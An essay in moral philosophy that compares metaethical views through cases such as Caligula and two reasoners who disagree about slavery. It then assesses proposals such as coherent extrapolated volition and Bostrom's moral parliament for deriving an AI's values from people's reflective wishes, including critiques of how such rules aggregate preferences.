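This fits what most people believe when they condemn Caligula, which is that the child's pain matters, and not only *to them*. Realists do not have to show that he has implicitly contradicted himself, as Korsgaard must, or that he would change his mind if he were more rational. They also have no difficulty with Chappell's version of the Tuesday case, because they can say agony is bad on any day of the week.

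Realists struggle to explain how anyone could know that Caligula is wrong. He knows every non-moral fact that we know, so we cannot have learned that he is wrong by observing something he missed. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street argues that realists have no good account of how our basic values came to match independent moral truths. Natural selection had a large influence on those values. For example, ancestors who cared about their children left more descendants.

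If natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to have led us to true moral judgements. A realist may reply that selection favoured people who could perceive moral truths, but this is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one explains the same facts. Parents who cared about their children raised more of them, whether or not it was true that children matter. Our judgement that they matter is then no better evidence than the judgements Oskar got from his upbringing.

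Enoch, a realist, replies that survival is usually good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards values that helped them survive, and so towards values that are roughly correct, even if nobody perceived a moral truth. This explains why the match between our values and the moral truth is not a coincidence, but only to someone who already accepts that survival is good, which is one of the judgements Street asked realists to defend.

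Scanlon thinks it is a mistake to demand an explanation of how people detect reasons. He takes facts about reasons to be basic and compares them to facts about numbers, since people can do arithmetic without detecting numbers. On his view, people find out what reasons there are by thinking carefully about what counts in favour of what, and he recommends reflective equilibrium as the way to do this. But Caligula has also thought carefully and reached an equilibrium. Scanlon can still say that Caligula's conclusions are false, but he cannot say that the method showed this, because both of them used it. The difference between their conclusions has to come from the judgements they began with.

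### What Caligula's equilibrium would validate

Suppose Caligula concludes, in wide reflective equilibrium, that he has reason to torture people. The table shows whether, according to each position, reflective equilibrium validates his conclusion in each of the three senses of "validate".

| Position | Is his conclusion true? | Is it reasonable for him to hold it? | Does it give other people reason to act on it? |
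| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street | Yes, relative to his values | Yes | Only if their own values do |
| Korsgaard | No | No, because whatever he values commits him to valuing his victims | No |
| Smith | No, because rational people would not all share his aim | Not if he knows that they would not | No |
| Moral realism | No | Realists disagree | No |

Only Street allows equilibrium to make Caligula's conclusion true. On her view, it is true only in the sense that it follows from his values, and he could have had any other values. Her view gives no support to the claim that torture is right in a sense that also binds the victim.

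Korsgaard and Smith object to Caligula's equilibrium mainly by denying that he could have reached it, so their answers depend on whether their arguments for that claim succeed. If valuing something does not commit a person to valuing humanity, Korsgaard has no other ground for calling him incoherent. If rational people would not converge, Smith has to say that Caligula has no reason to torture and that we have no reason to be kind.

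Realists can say that Caligula, like the juror who trusted forged evidence, reasoned as well as anyone could from where he started. Or they can agree with Kelly and McGrath that his careful reasoning did not make his conclusion reasonable.

Under all four positions, Caligula's victims have no reason to submit. The positions differ over whether the people around him have reason to help. A courtier might be devoted to Caligula, feel nothing for the prisoners, and feel the same after any amount of reflection. On Street's view, this courtier has reason to hold the prisoners down. Korsgaard and the realists think he has reason to let them go, and Smith agrees if rational people would converge on mercy. A second ideally coherent Caligula would be a less reliable helper than the courtier, because he would want the first Caligula to suffer too.

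## Whether we can reject another person's equilibrium without assuming our own

A realist who calls Caligula's conclusion false relies on her own judgement that his victims' pain matters, and Caligula can call her conclusion false by relying on his own judgement. The same difficulty arises between people who have much more in common.

Suppose Ruth and Edmund have each reached wide reflective equilibrium. Ruth thinks that nobody may own another person. Edmund thinks his country may keep the hill people as slaves because it defeated their grandparents in a war. He knows that they are as intelligent as he is and that they hate being slaves, and he owns none himself. Ruth therefore cannot correct him by showing that his view rests on a false belief about them or on his own profit. When Ruth and Edmund meet, each learns that a careful, well-informed person has come to the opposite conclusion.

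### Where the two paths divided

Scanlon would advise Ruth to find out where she and Edmund diverged. *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a class handout, quotes his procedure at length. If they began with different considered judgements, she must ask whether his were correct and whether he was right to reject hers. If they made different choices later, when a principle conflicted with a judgement, she must ask whether his choices were reasonable and whether she should revise her own.

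Edmund and Ruth both began by thinking that a victor may enslave an enemy soldier whose life he spares. But Edmund also thought that families share in their ancestors' defeats, while Ruth thought that nobody should pay for what someone else did. Both later faced the objection that the soldiers' children had not lost any war. Ruth decided that the children must go free, and then began to doubt that anyone may enslave the soldiers either. Edmund decided that children inherit their parents' standing, much as they inherit citizenship.

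Ruth finds the comparison with citizenship weak, because citizens can usually emigrate. Edmund replies that some countries forbid it, and that even a newborn citizen will owe obedience to laws she never accepted. Ruth may then have to rethink what citizens owe, and Scanlon allows that this can upset her equilibrium, though it need not. If she still thinks Edmund's view about families is wrong, the method does not commit her to calling his principles justified. She would have to do so only if she judged his starting points and all his later steps to be sound.

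The handout asks whether Scanlon means that Ruth was not in equilibrium until she had considered Edmund's reasoning. On a strict reading she was not, because wide equilibrium requires her to consider all the relevant arguments, including his. But the handout also asks what happens if two people consider each other's reasoning and still disagree. Ruth and Edmund might argue until each could state the other's case perfectly. Edmund could then apply Scanlon's procedure to Ruth, conclude that she was wrong about families from the start, and dismiss her equilibrium as she dismisses his.

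Scanlon has a different answer for cases where Ruth finds nothing to criticise in either path. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would call the result pluralism rather than relativism, because judging two views equally justified is as objective as judging one better. That may be right about two careful views on how to balance liberty against equality. But it would not help Ruth decide what to do about the hill people, because her view and Edmund's could not both be true, even if they were equally justified.

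### Ruth's own mistakes

Ruth can't reject Edmund's equilibrium just because he started from a false judgement about families, unless she also rejects her own. She started out believing that a victor may enslave his prisoners, a view she now thinks is terrible. If one false starting judgement were enough to spoil an equilibrium, we would have to reject the equilibrium of anyone who has learned much from reflection, since they will have given up some of what they first thought.

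She could reply that Edmund made more mistakes than she did, but she is judging by her current views. Edmund would say that she began with a sound judgement about prisoners and lost it. She could also say that she corrected her mistakes while he kept his. If slavery is wrong, this is true, and it explains how he reached a false conclusion. But he would say the same about her, and the fact that he kept his mistakes does not show that he was any less careful.

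Ruth might try to distinguish reasonable mistakes from unreasonable ones. But she and Edmund made the same mistake about prisoners, so she would have to argue that his view about families was the unreasonable one. She would then need an account of which starting judgements are reasonable, and Kelly and McGrath complained that reflective equilibrium does not supply one.

### A mistake of fact and not of method

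The philosopher David Lewis would let Ruth reject Edmund's view without finding any fault in how he reached it. Lewis held that our intuitions "are simply opinions", and that philosophers should try to bring their opinions into equilibrium. Two philosophers who disagree about whether there are gods may both do this as carefully as possible. Neither has made a mistake of method, but at least one of them is mistaken about what exists. Similarly, Edmund may have reasoned perfectly well and be wrong about slavery. (On Street's view of reasons, it is harder to say what he would be wrong about.)

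Lewis's answer lets Ruth disagree with Edmund without first proving him careless, but it doesn't give her a reason to think the mistake is his rather than hers. Some critics of reflective equilibrium, including Stich, have suggested that it is arbitrary for people to trust their own intuitions rather than other people's.

Yuri Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks this misdescribes what Ruth does. She begins with the thought that slavery is wrong, not with the premise that *she* finds it wrong, treated as special evidence. Cath cites Ralph Wedgwood's point that a person can base a moral belief directly on her own intuitions, but can use someone else's only through a belief about what that person thinks. This explains well why Ruth has to start from her own views. But now that she has learned what Edmund thinks, she still has to decide how much that should matter to her.

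Cath also doubts that people like Edmund must be unreasonable. He discusses Kelly and McGrath's example of a man who thinks random killing is a duty. If the man is otherwise as much like us as possible, reflection should soon remove this belief. If he has many other perverse beliefs, or is far surer of this one than of anything else, he will probably keep it. But then he starts so far from us that Cath finds it much less obvious that his conclusion is unreasonable *for him*. Perhaps we call him unreasonable only because we see overwhelming reasons against killing that he cannot see.

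Edmund is a harder case for Cath because he agrees with Ruth about most things. The more he agrees with her, the more we would expect reflection to have changed his mind about slavery. He still believes in it because his view about inherited defeat supports it, and he presumably does not apply that view consistently. If he has never asked himself whether he should go to prison for a robbery his grandfather committed, he has not finished reflecting. If he has asked and thinks he should, he is less like Ruth than he seemed.

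Kelly and McGrath wanted people to start only from judgements they are justified in holding, but Cath argues that this would not exclude every perverse judgement. On most accounts, people can be justified in believing something false. On some accounts, a person is justified in believing whatever seems true to her as long as she knows of no reason to doubt it, and random killing might seem right to someone. A stricter rule could let people start only from what they *know*. But then the objection to reflective equilibrium would merely be that it can lead to false beliefs, which Kelly and McGrath did not count as an objection.

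DePaul offers Edmund another defence. According to the handout, he argues that anyone who does not use reflective equilibrium must irrationally stop reflecting, leave out some of her beliefs for no reason, or refuse to believe what seems most likely to her after reflection. If so, Edmund would have been irrational to give up his belief in slavery while everything he had considered seemed to him to support it. But DePaul does not claim that rational people will have true or even justified beliefs. He grants that someone with "enough screwy initial beliefs" could end up accepting almost anything.

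### Evidence that supports only one of them

DePaul's defence assumes that Edmund must go by what seems likely to him, but the handout notes that a person can have grounds for giving up a belief without realising it. Setiya emphasises this possibility in *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2013). He thinks disagreement will lead us to scepticism unless we stop treating intuition, coherence or reflective equilibrium as the basis of moral knowledge.

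Kurth (2013), in a review of Setiya's *Knowing Right from Wrong*, discusses a case in which Edmund's moral beliefs are coherent but wrong, and Ruth disagrees with him. If coherence is enough to justify a belief, Edmund is fully justified. Ruth can then dismiss his view only by presuming, without any grounds, that her own beliefs are more reliable. Setiya calls this epistemic egoism and thinks it is indefensible.

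On Setiya's alternative, the evidence for a moral belief consists of the non-moral facts that make it true. Slavery is wrong because, among other things, it forces people to work and lets their owners sell their children, so evidence that it does these things is evidence that it is wrong. Ruth does not have to be able to state the general principle that connects such facts with wrongness, although the principle itself must be justified. She and Edmund know the same facts about the hill people, but those facts support only her belief, so justification in ethics is, as Kurth puts it, "biased toward the truth".

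Setiya's account matches how people defend their moral beliefs. If someone asked Ruth why slavery is wrong, she would describe what happens to the slaves, not how well her beliefs fit together. The account also lets her answer the charge of egoism by pointing to the evidence, without claiming to be a better judge.

But Edmund will point to evidence too. He thinks it is permissible to keep the hill people as slaves because the grandparents surrendered. If Setiya is right, the surrender is no evidence for this, but Edmund cannot discover that from the facts of the war. He would first have to give up the principle that makes the surrender seem relevant. So there may be a real difference between his position and Ruth's that neither of them can use to persuade the other.

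Kurth doubts both parts of Setiya's argument. The principles that connect the facts with wrongness need justification themselves, and Setiya's defence of them relies on the hope that human beings are by nature disposed to believe moral truths. Setiya allows that we could have this disposition even if most people's moral beliefs were false, so the long history of slavery does not refute him, but it doesn't support his hope either. Kurth also wonders whether egoism is so bad. Gibbard, for instance, has argued that judging how to live requires some deference to oneself.

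### Whether Ruth should be less sure

If two equally good bookkeepers add up the same column and get different totals, both should be less confident until they have checked. Conciliationists think moral disagreement should affect people in much the same way. A philosopher interviewed by 3:16 AM explains that the point is to cast doubt on a person's reliability, not her rationality. Ruth can be sure she has reasoned well and still wonder whether her answer is right, because Edmund seems to have reasoned well too.

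In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci presents a numerical version of the threat, though he resists its conclusion. The argument is that if everyone in a group of *n* people disagrees with everyone else, and I have no special reason to think I am better placed than the others, the chance that I am right is at most one in *n*. For Ruth and Edmund, that is one in two.

How much confidence Ruth should lose depends on how reliable she thinks Edmund is. Suppose she answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly nine times in ten, had no view about slavery before she considered it, and makes mistakes independently of Edmund. The table shows how sure she should be after they disagree.

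| How often Edmund is right | How sure Ruth should be that she is right |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 10% | 99% |

In the last row, Edmund is so unreliable that his disagreement makes her *more* confident than the 90% she began with.

Ruth therefore needs to estimate Edmund's reliability without assuming that he is wrong about slavery. Otherwise she could dismiss anyone who disagreed with her. She could do this for many real defenders of slavery, because they profited from it and rarely had to answer to the people they owned. She can know that such conditions distort judgement without assuming anything about slavery. This is the best way to reject someone's equilibrium without assuming one's own, but it does not work on Edmund, because he has no stake in slavery.

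She might compare his record on other moral questions with hers, but she would have to decide which answers were right. To be fair to him, she could set aside her views about consent, suffering and what children owe for their parents' acts, but then she would have very little left with which to judge anyone's reliability, including her own. If she then gave the two of them an even chance of being right, it would be because she had discarded nearly all her evidence.

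Still, Edmund agrees with Ruth about a great deal, so it would be odd if his disagreement counted for nothing. Perhaps it should make her slightly less sure. She should also consider who else agrees or disagrees with each of them. Edmund's neighbours add hardly any support to his view if they all learned it from the same schoolbook. The hill people also have considered judgements about slavery, and Edmund has to take their disagreement into account if he expects Ruth to consider his.

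Even if both became only 50% confident in their own views, they should not treat slavery and freedom as equally acceptable. Edmund would have to admit an even chance that his country was committing one of the worst wrongs. If the hill people were freed and Ruth was mistaken, the owners would lose labour they were entitled to. Edmund could resist this conclusion only by finding a comparably serious wrong in freeing the hill people.

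### False, unreasonable and to blame

People who reject a view like Edmund's often fail to distinguish three claims: that the view is false, that he is unreasonable to hold it, and that he is to blame. The first is about slavery, the second is about how well he has responded to the considerations available to him, and the third is about whether others may hold his conduct against him.

A woman might grow up in a remote valley where everyone she trusts, including some of the slaves, tells her that slavery is just, and she might still believe it after thinking about it as hard as anyone there could. Her belief would be false, but it may be reasonable, and it would be harsh to blame her for it. Edmund's cousin has the same belief, but he burns letters from escaped slaves to avoid reading them. He is both unreasonable and to blame, because he avoids the evidence on purpose.

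A person can also be unreasonable without being to blame. Kauppinen and Hirvelä distinguish justified belief from merely blameless belief, and the distinction applies to conduct too. A soldier whose captors have broken his ability to weigh evidence may believe absurd things and act on them. We would excuse him without calling his beliefs reasonable.

Philosophers disagree about how far upbringing excuses people. *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits* places a few extreme characters, including one raised in complete isolation, outside the moral community. It counts Huckleberry Finn as a borderline case and takes no firm view of people or societies moving from one morality to another. Many slaveholders lived in such societies, so we may often be unable to say whether they were to blame, even if we are certain they were wrong.

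Careful reflection may make Edmund both more reasonable and more to blame. The woman in the valley can say she never heard the case against slavery, but Edmund has heard all of it, knows what the hill people suffer, and still thinks they should remain slaves.

### What others may do about Edmund

If slavery is wrong, the hill people may escape and Ruth may help them, whatever she thinks of Edmund's reasoning or character. Similarly, if a driver's brakes fail through no fault of his own, bystanders may force his car off the road before it hits a crowd. They may do this because the crowd is in danger. The driver's innocence does not give him a right to keep going, but it does mean that they should not hurt him more than they need to and that it would be wrong to punish him afterwards.

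Ruth's other verdicts affect what else she may do. If Edmund is reasonable, she has more cause to argue with him and to listen to him on other subjects. If he is not to blame, she should not try to make him suffer for what he believes. But she doesn't have to finish arguing with him before she hides a runaway.

Edmund will reason in the same way. He thinks Ruth's view is false, so he may think he is permitted to stop her and return the runaway. If slavery is wrong, he is not permitted to do this, however sincerely he believes he is. Neither can establish whether he is permitted by a procedure the other accepts.

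The hill people would remain slaves while Ruth and Edmund tried to justify themselves to each other, so requiring both to do this before acting is less impartial than it sounds. It also leaves the hill people out of the conversation, although Edmund most needs to justify himself to them. When Ruth helps the runaway, she does have to rely on her own moral judgement that nobody should be a slave because of a war their grandparents lost, but she does not also have to claim that her beliefs are in equilibrium.

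## Deriving an AI's values from what people would want on reflection

Ruth relies on her own moral judgement when she hides one runaway. People who chose the goals of an AI powerful enough to reshape the world would be making moral judgements on everyone's behalf, and if their values were as distorted as Edmund's, the result might be impossible to undo. Some AI researchers would therefore have such a system work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, and then act on the answer, rather than write moral principles into it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity.

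Deriving an AI's values from what people would want on reflection gives reflection a larger role than Rawls did. A person who reaches reflective equilibrium can keep questioning her view, and others can ignore it. The AI would act on a prediction of what people would conclude, even though nobody had yet done the reflecting.

### Whose wishes, and how the AI would idealise them

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the best-known version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

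Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to every living person and to much harder questions. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if four things were different.

- They *knew more*, so that they no longer wanted things because of a factual mistake.
- They *thought faster*, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better.
- They *were more the people they wished they were*. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI disregards his wish to kill.
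- They *had grown up farther together*. The AI predicts how people would influence one another, not what each would decide alone in a padded cell.

The first two changes are much like considering the facts and arguments in wide reflective equilibrium. The third is riskier. Himmler regarded his pity as a burden, so if he had been more the person he wished he were, he might have felt none. Huck thought he was too weak to do right, and a stronger Huck would have handed Jim over. Yudkowsky expects that most people who wish to be better wish to be kinder, but he admits that this is an intuition.

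The AI then looks for coherence, by which Yudkowsky means strong agreement between different people's extrapolated wishes, not a fit among one person's beliefs. The strength and consistency of a preference matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so 10% of humanity with a strong and consistent preference might outweigh 60% with a slight and self-contradictory one. A wish also counts for less if the AI cannot predict it reliably or could not easily explain it to the person as she is now.

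He also wanted it to be easier to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists, but a poor one for filling people's lives with it now. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely rather than guess.

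Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules for weighing agreement. He now saw CEV as only a starting procedure that people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. Requiring wide agreement for every change might make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace, so he no longer wanted to commit to those rules, which also made their protection of minorities uncertain.

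A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident they can give an AI a very complicated goal, and advises against trying it with the first advanced AI anyone builds.

### Why include everyone

Yudkowsky thinks the programmers of such an AI would be ordinary people with no right to a bigger say than anyone else. To test what fairness requires of them, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build the AI and cautious enough to fear that they are wrong about something important. If he told them to adopt liberal values, they would refuse, just as he would refuse if they told him to follow the Qur'an. But he could advise them to extrapolate everyone's wishes, and they could give him the same advice, since each side expects that people would agree with it if they knew more.

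He also wants to leave room for moral progress. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and we may be doing something our descendants will find just as horrifying. Designers who wrote their own principles into the AI might preserve that practice forever. Arbital's example is ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Finally, people have less reason to fight over who builds the AI if everyone's wishes will count regardless.

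Arbital compares the agreement to one between two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to settle the question by experiment. However, an electron has one mass, while Arbital concedes that two people's extrapolated wishes may differ. If Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes would differ from the terrorists', the two sides can agree on the procedure only because neither knows who will lose.

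None of these reasons implies that the outcome would be morally right. In 2004, Yudkowsky said that CEV would have no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He claimed at most that people have reason to go along with the result. Arbital goes further and says that when a person uses the word "right", it refers to that person's own extrapolated volition. If so, Caligula would be correct to call torture right.

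"Everyone" means everyone now alive, including infants and tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals, the dead and people not yet born. Arbital's main reason is that the living are an obvious group for people to agree on without a long negotiation, and they can include others later if they would want to on reflection. Arbital also mentions that those left out are not here to protest, which is a worrying reason because those least able to protest are often treated worst. Arbital does not use this reason to exclude living people who are powerless, because ignoring them would be unfair.

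### One person's reflection, or a parliament's

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely. Paul Christiano, also an AI researcher, avoided the problem of combining people's wishes by relying on one person. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains his proposal, we make a mathematical model of a single human brain and describe an environment in which it would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI then adopts whatever utility function the brain would produce, meaning a rule that gives every possible world a score. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes a similar idea as

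U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

Nobody has to run the process, because the definition already fixes its result and the AI would only estimate it. In the same way, the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is definite even though we can't count them. Christiano claimed only that his proposal gave the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, not that it solved the problem of controlling AI.

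The result depends heavily on whose brain it is. If it were Oskar's, centuries of undisturbed thought might make his exclusionary theory more systematic, and he would never spend a winter with a family from the minority. Even if he had a computer that could tell him what other people thought, he would still have to decide whether to ask and whom to believe.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses CEV and the alternative of telling an AI to do what is morally right and leaving it to find out what that is. The alternative should appeal to moral realists, but the AI would need some way to find the truth. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a sufficiently rational AI would recognise moral truths much as it would recognise mathematical ones. A commenter replies by comparing possible beliefs to a spider's web with many clusters, each coherent. In this picture,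 reasoning takes a thinker from wherever she starts towards one of the clusters, but nothing marks the true ones, so she may well end up in a false one.

Bostrom also proposed a parliament for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. They bargain as if one randomly drawn vote would decide the matter, though the option with the most votes actually wins. The pretence gives small groups of delegates something to bargain with. According to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, the delegates were also not supposed to blackmail one another, but nobody had specified exactly what counted as blackmail. Yudkowsky later suggested using such a parliament to combine the wishes of different people.

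### A thousand people and a minority of fifty

In an invented example, a thousand people share a valley with a minority of 50, and all thousand want the AI to burn the minority's homes. Of these, 900 want this because they believe the minority poisoned the wells and killed their children. The other 100 know this is false and want the minority's suffering for its own sake.

The AI predicts what each person would want if they knew more. The 900 would learn that the poison was arsenic from the local rock, and would stop wanting to burn anyone's home. The 100 have nothing to learn, so they would still want to burn the homes. Support for burning the homes therefore falls from 1,000 people to 100.

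But the 900 may stop wanting to harm the minority without objecting when others harm it. Some people who learn that a hated neighbour is innocent feel ashamed and want to protect him, while others lose interest. Suppose each of the 100 wants the burning at strength 6, each member of the minority opposes it at strength 10, and the 900 are either indifferent or opposed at strength 1. The table compares three rules for combining these wishes.

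| What the 900 think, and whether the AI counts the minority | Majority of those who care | Total strength | Total strength, with objections counted five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent; minority not counted | Burn, 100 to 0 | Burn, 600 to 0 | Burn, 600 to 0 |
| Indifferent; minority counted | Burn, 100 to 50 | Burn, 600 to 500 | Spare, 2,500 to 600 |
| Mildly opposed; minority not counted | Spare, 900 to 100 | Spare, 900 to 600 | Spare, 4,500 to 600 |

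When the 900 are indifferent and the AI does not count the minority, the 100 get their way under every rule, even the one that gives objections extra weight, because the AI ignores everyone who objects. If the AI does count the minority, their homes are saved only under the rule that gives objections extra weight. If the 900 are mildly opposed, they protect the minority under all three rules, but not very securely, because if the 100 wanted the burning as much as the minority dreaded it, total strength would be 1,000 for burning and 900 against.

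Yudkowsky's original rules come closest to the last column, although he gave no number. Giving objections extra weight protects people from new harms, but it also makes it harder to end harms that others are already doing to them. Suppose that the minority are already slaves of the 100, and the AI is considering whether to free them. The owners now object and, with the same strengths, defeat emancipation by 3,000 to 500. They still win by 3,000 to 1,400 if the 900 mildly support emancipation.

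Yudkowsky hoped that love would add up while hatreds cancelled out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, wanted much the same. But hatreds cancel only if the two sides are about equally strong, so if a thousand people hate fifty, the fifty cannot cancel that hatred by hating them back.

Adding up the strengths of people's wishes also requires a common scale, since people cannot just report how strongly they feel. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg considers a rule that rescales each person's scores for the possible outcomes so that everyone's scores have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who wants only one outcome and thinks all the others equally worthless.

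Bob's scores are almost all the same, so the rule has to set the remaining one far above the others to give him the required variance. With a million possible outcomes and a variance of 1, his favourite ends up about 1,000 points above the rest. For someone who thinks half the outcomes are good and half are bad, the gap between the two groups is only 2 points. Bob therefore outvotes about 500 such people, and with enough possible outcomes he could outvote billions.

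### How cruel people could win in a parliament

Bostrom's parliament gives every group some bargaining power, so the 100 have some as well as the minority. They are 100 of the 1,050 people in the valley, so the delegates must bargain as if there were a 9.5% chance that the 100 would decide everything. Suppose the 100 would use that power to inflict the worst torment the AI could devise, which would reduce the well-being of each member of the minority by 100 units. The minority's delegates would count this as an expected loss of 9.5 units per member.

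The 100 now offer to settle for burning the homes, which would leave each member of the minority 9 units worse off. If the minority would rather have their homes burned for certain than face a small chance of the torment, both sides gain by agreeing. The minority's own delegates therefore vote to burn the homes. If the 100 had threatened something worse, they could have demanded more.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, describes the same process at the scale of humanity, with a tiny group of fanatics who believe that all heretics deserve to suffer as much as possible. The fanatics are not bluffing, so a ban on blackmail may not apply to them. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. If 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, that 1% can claim the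 whole future. He thought this was more than enough reason not to have delegates bargain as if someone would draw a vote at random.

Cederborg argues that without that pretence, a majority no longer has to bargain with anyone. If 51% of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, the AI will do so. In ordinary politics such a majority would probably hold back, because persecuting half the country could start a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk. Designers also can't restrict the AI to changes that make nobody worse off, because among billions of people somebody will object whatever it does, even if it does nothing.

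Cederborg suggests restricting which wishes count. A wish about Steve would count only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. In the valley, the AI would then ignore the 100's wish to hurt the minority, however strong it was, and the 100 could not use it as a threat.

The rule deals well with open cruelty but less well with cruelty that people mistake for kindness. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save a heretic's soul, and the designers would have to decide whether his motive counts as concern for the heretic's well-being. The rule may also exclude reasonable wishes. A widow who wants her husband's murderer in prison is not thinking of the murderer's well-being, and he would not approve. The designers could make an exception for her, but only by relying on their own view of who deserves what.

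### Whether most people would want good things

The valley has only 100 people who are cruel on reflection, but Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that only 20% of humanity is kind. The other 80% might vote to let anyone do whatever they like with their own computers, including creating conscious minds and torturing them. The 80% would lose nothing, and the victims could not vote against it because they would not exist yet. He thinks this outcome is unlikely but admits that CEV does not rule it out.

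Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about moral philosophy, is more worried that many people's values may be bad even on reflection. In a comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, he suggests that people's basic norms only loosely determine their moral views, which depend heavily on the status games they play. Some of these games may make people want to protect their views against further reflection. For example, a young man who has earned his friends' respect by despising the minority may not want an AI to consider what he would think if he knew its members better.

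Respecting the young man's wish would leave his contempt unchanged, but overriding it would mean extrapolating him in a way he rejects. Yudkowsky cannot easily choose to override it, because he wants the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish. He could say that the young man would welcome reflection if he knew more. That may be true if the young man is only afraid of losing his friends, but it is less likely if he regards open-mindedness as a vice.

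Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill also doubt that people would converge on good values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, they think it unlikely, even in favourable conditions, that most people would come to recognise what is best and be motivated to bring it about. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, people might learn them but not care enough to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

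They are more hopeful about a future in which only some people have good values and bargain with the rest. For example, a man who wants a palace and a woman who wants to end suffering in distant galaxies can both get most of what they want. But they warn that threats could ruin such bargains, as threats did in the parliament. Bargaining works best when people are indifferent to what others care about, and worst when they want to destroy it.

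### Choosing how to idealise

Even one person may not have a single extrapolated volition. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith criticises the view that a person ought to value whatever some idealised version of her would value. He argues that she could idealise herself in many ways, which may lead to different results, and that she has to use her present values to choose among them. He thinks the view suffers from circularity and indeterminacy.

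Idealised versions of Oskar may disagree about the minority's land even if they all know every fact and have unlimited time to think. Imagine that one spends a century in a library, another living among the minority, and a third in conversation with his old teacher. They may reach different views because what moves a person depends partly on whom he has lived with and which arguments he heard first. If we ask Oskar which of the three should speak for him, he may choose the teacher's pupil. If we choose the one who lived among the minority, it is because we already think that familiarity improves people's judgement of their neighbours.

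Yudkowsky was aware of the circle and pointed out that nobody can define wisdom by asking what definition she would choose if she were wiser. His solution is to begin with simpler changes, such as knowing more and thinking faster, then ask the improved person what counts as wisdom, and repeat. This gives the process a starting point, but different starting procedures might lead to different stable results. Yudkowsky accepts this, provided that people end up somewhere nice to live. But this condition may not rule out the third Oskar's values, because he may think a valley without the minority is a nice place to live.

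Carlsmith still thinks idealisation can be useful. Someone who already values a thing can be mistaken about how to get it, and can decide to trust what an imagined adviser would say. The 900 wanted their children to be safe, and burning the homes would not have made anyone safer, so they can recognise their mistake by their own standards. The 100 have made no such mistake, so to change their values, an AI would have to choose a form of reflection because it led to better ones.

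### Leaving people out

The main argument against leaving the 100 out from the start is that the designers would have to decide whom to exclude, and their own values may be distorted. Suppose the designers come from among the 900 and choose whose wishes count before anyone has learned the truth about the wells. They would probably include the 100, who seem to them only a little harsh, and exclude the minority, whom they believe to be murderers. The AI might then never consult the people who most needed its protection.

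Yudkowsky gives the same answer to a reader who suggests extrapolating only the wisest people. The programmers would have to define wisdom, which he calls taking over the world by proxy, and al-Qaeda's programmers would choose their own wise men. He adds that if even the best people are not good enough as they are, we need to extrapolate them anyway, so we may as well extrapolate everyone.

A commenter on the Arbital page points out that giving everyone equal weight is not neutral either, since others might want to weight people by their present influence or include everyone who has ever lived. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so they may not be the best way to avoid conflict. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that equal weights will avoid conflict, but a weaker one to the claim that they are fair,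 because powerful people would resist almost any fair arrangement.

Yudkowsky would let the programmers refuse to run the AI but not alter its conclusions. They might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could try another way of extrapolating what people would want, but he thinks that after about three attempts they would just be looking for a result they liked. A judge with distorted values could still do a lot of damage by rejecting a good outcome. Yudkowsky notes that most abolitionists in America in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether to abolish slavery if it led to that.

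Arbital suggests a more elaborate check for the case where most people turn out to be selfish on reflection. The AI first extrapolates what everyone would want on reflection. It then predicts whether the people who contributed to the project would, on reflection, find the result too horrible to allow. If so, it repeats the extrapolation but leaves out whatever parts of people would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The AI then predicts how the contributors would vote on the new result after reflection, and shuts down if they would reject it too.

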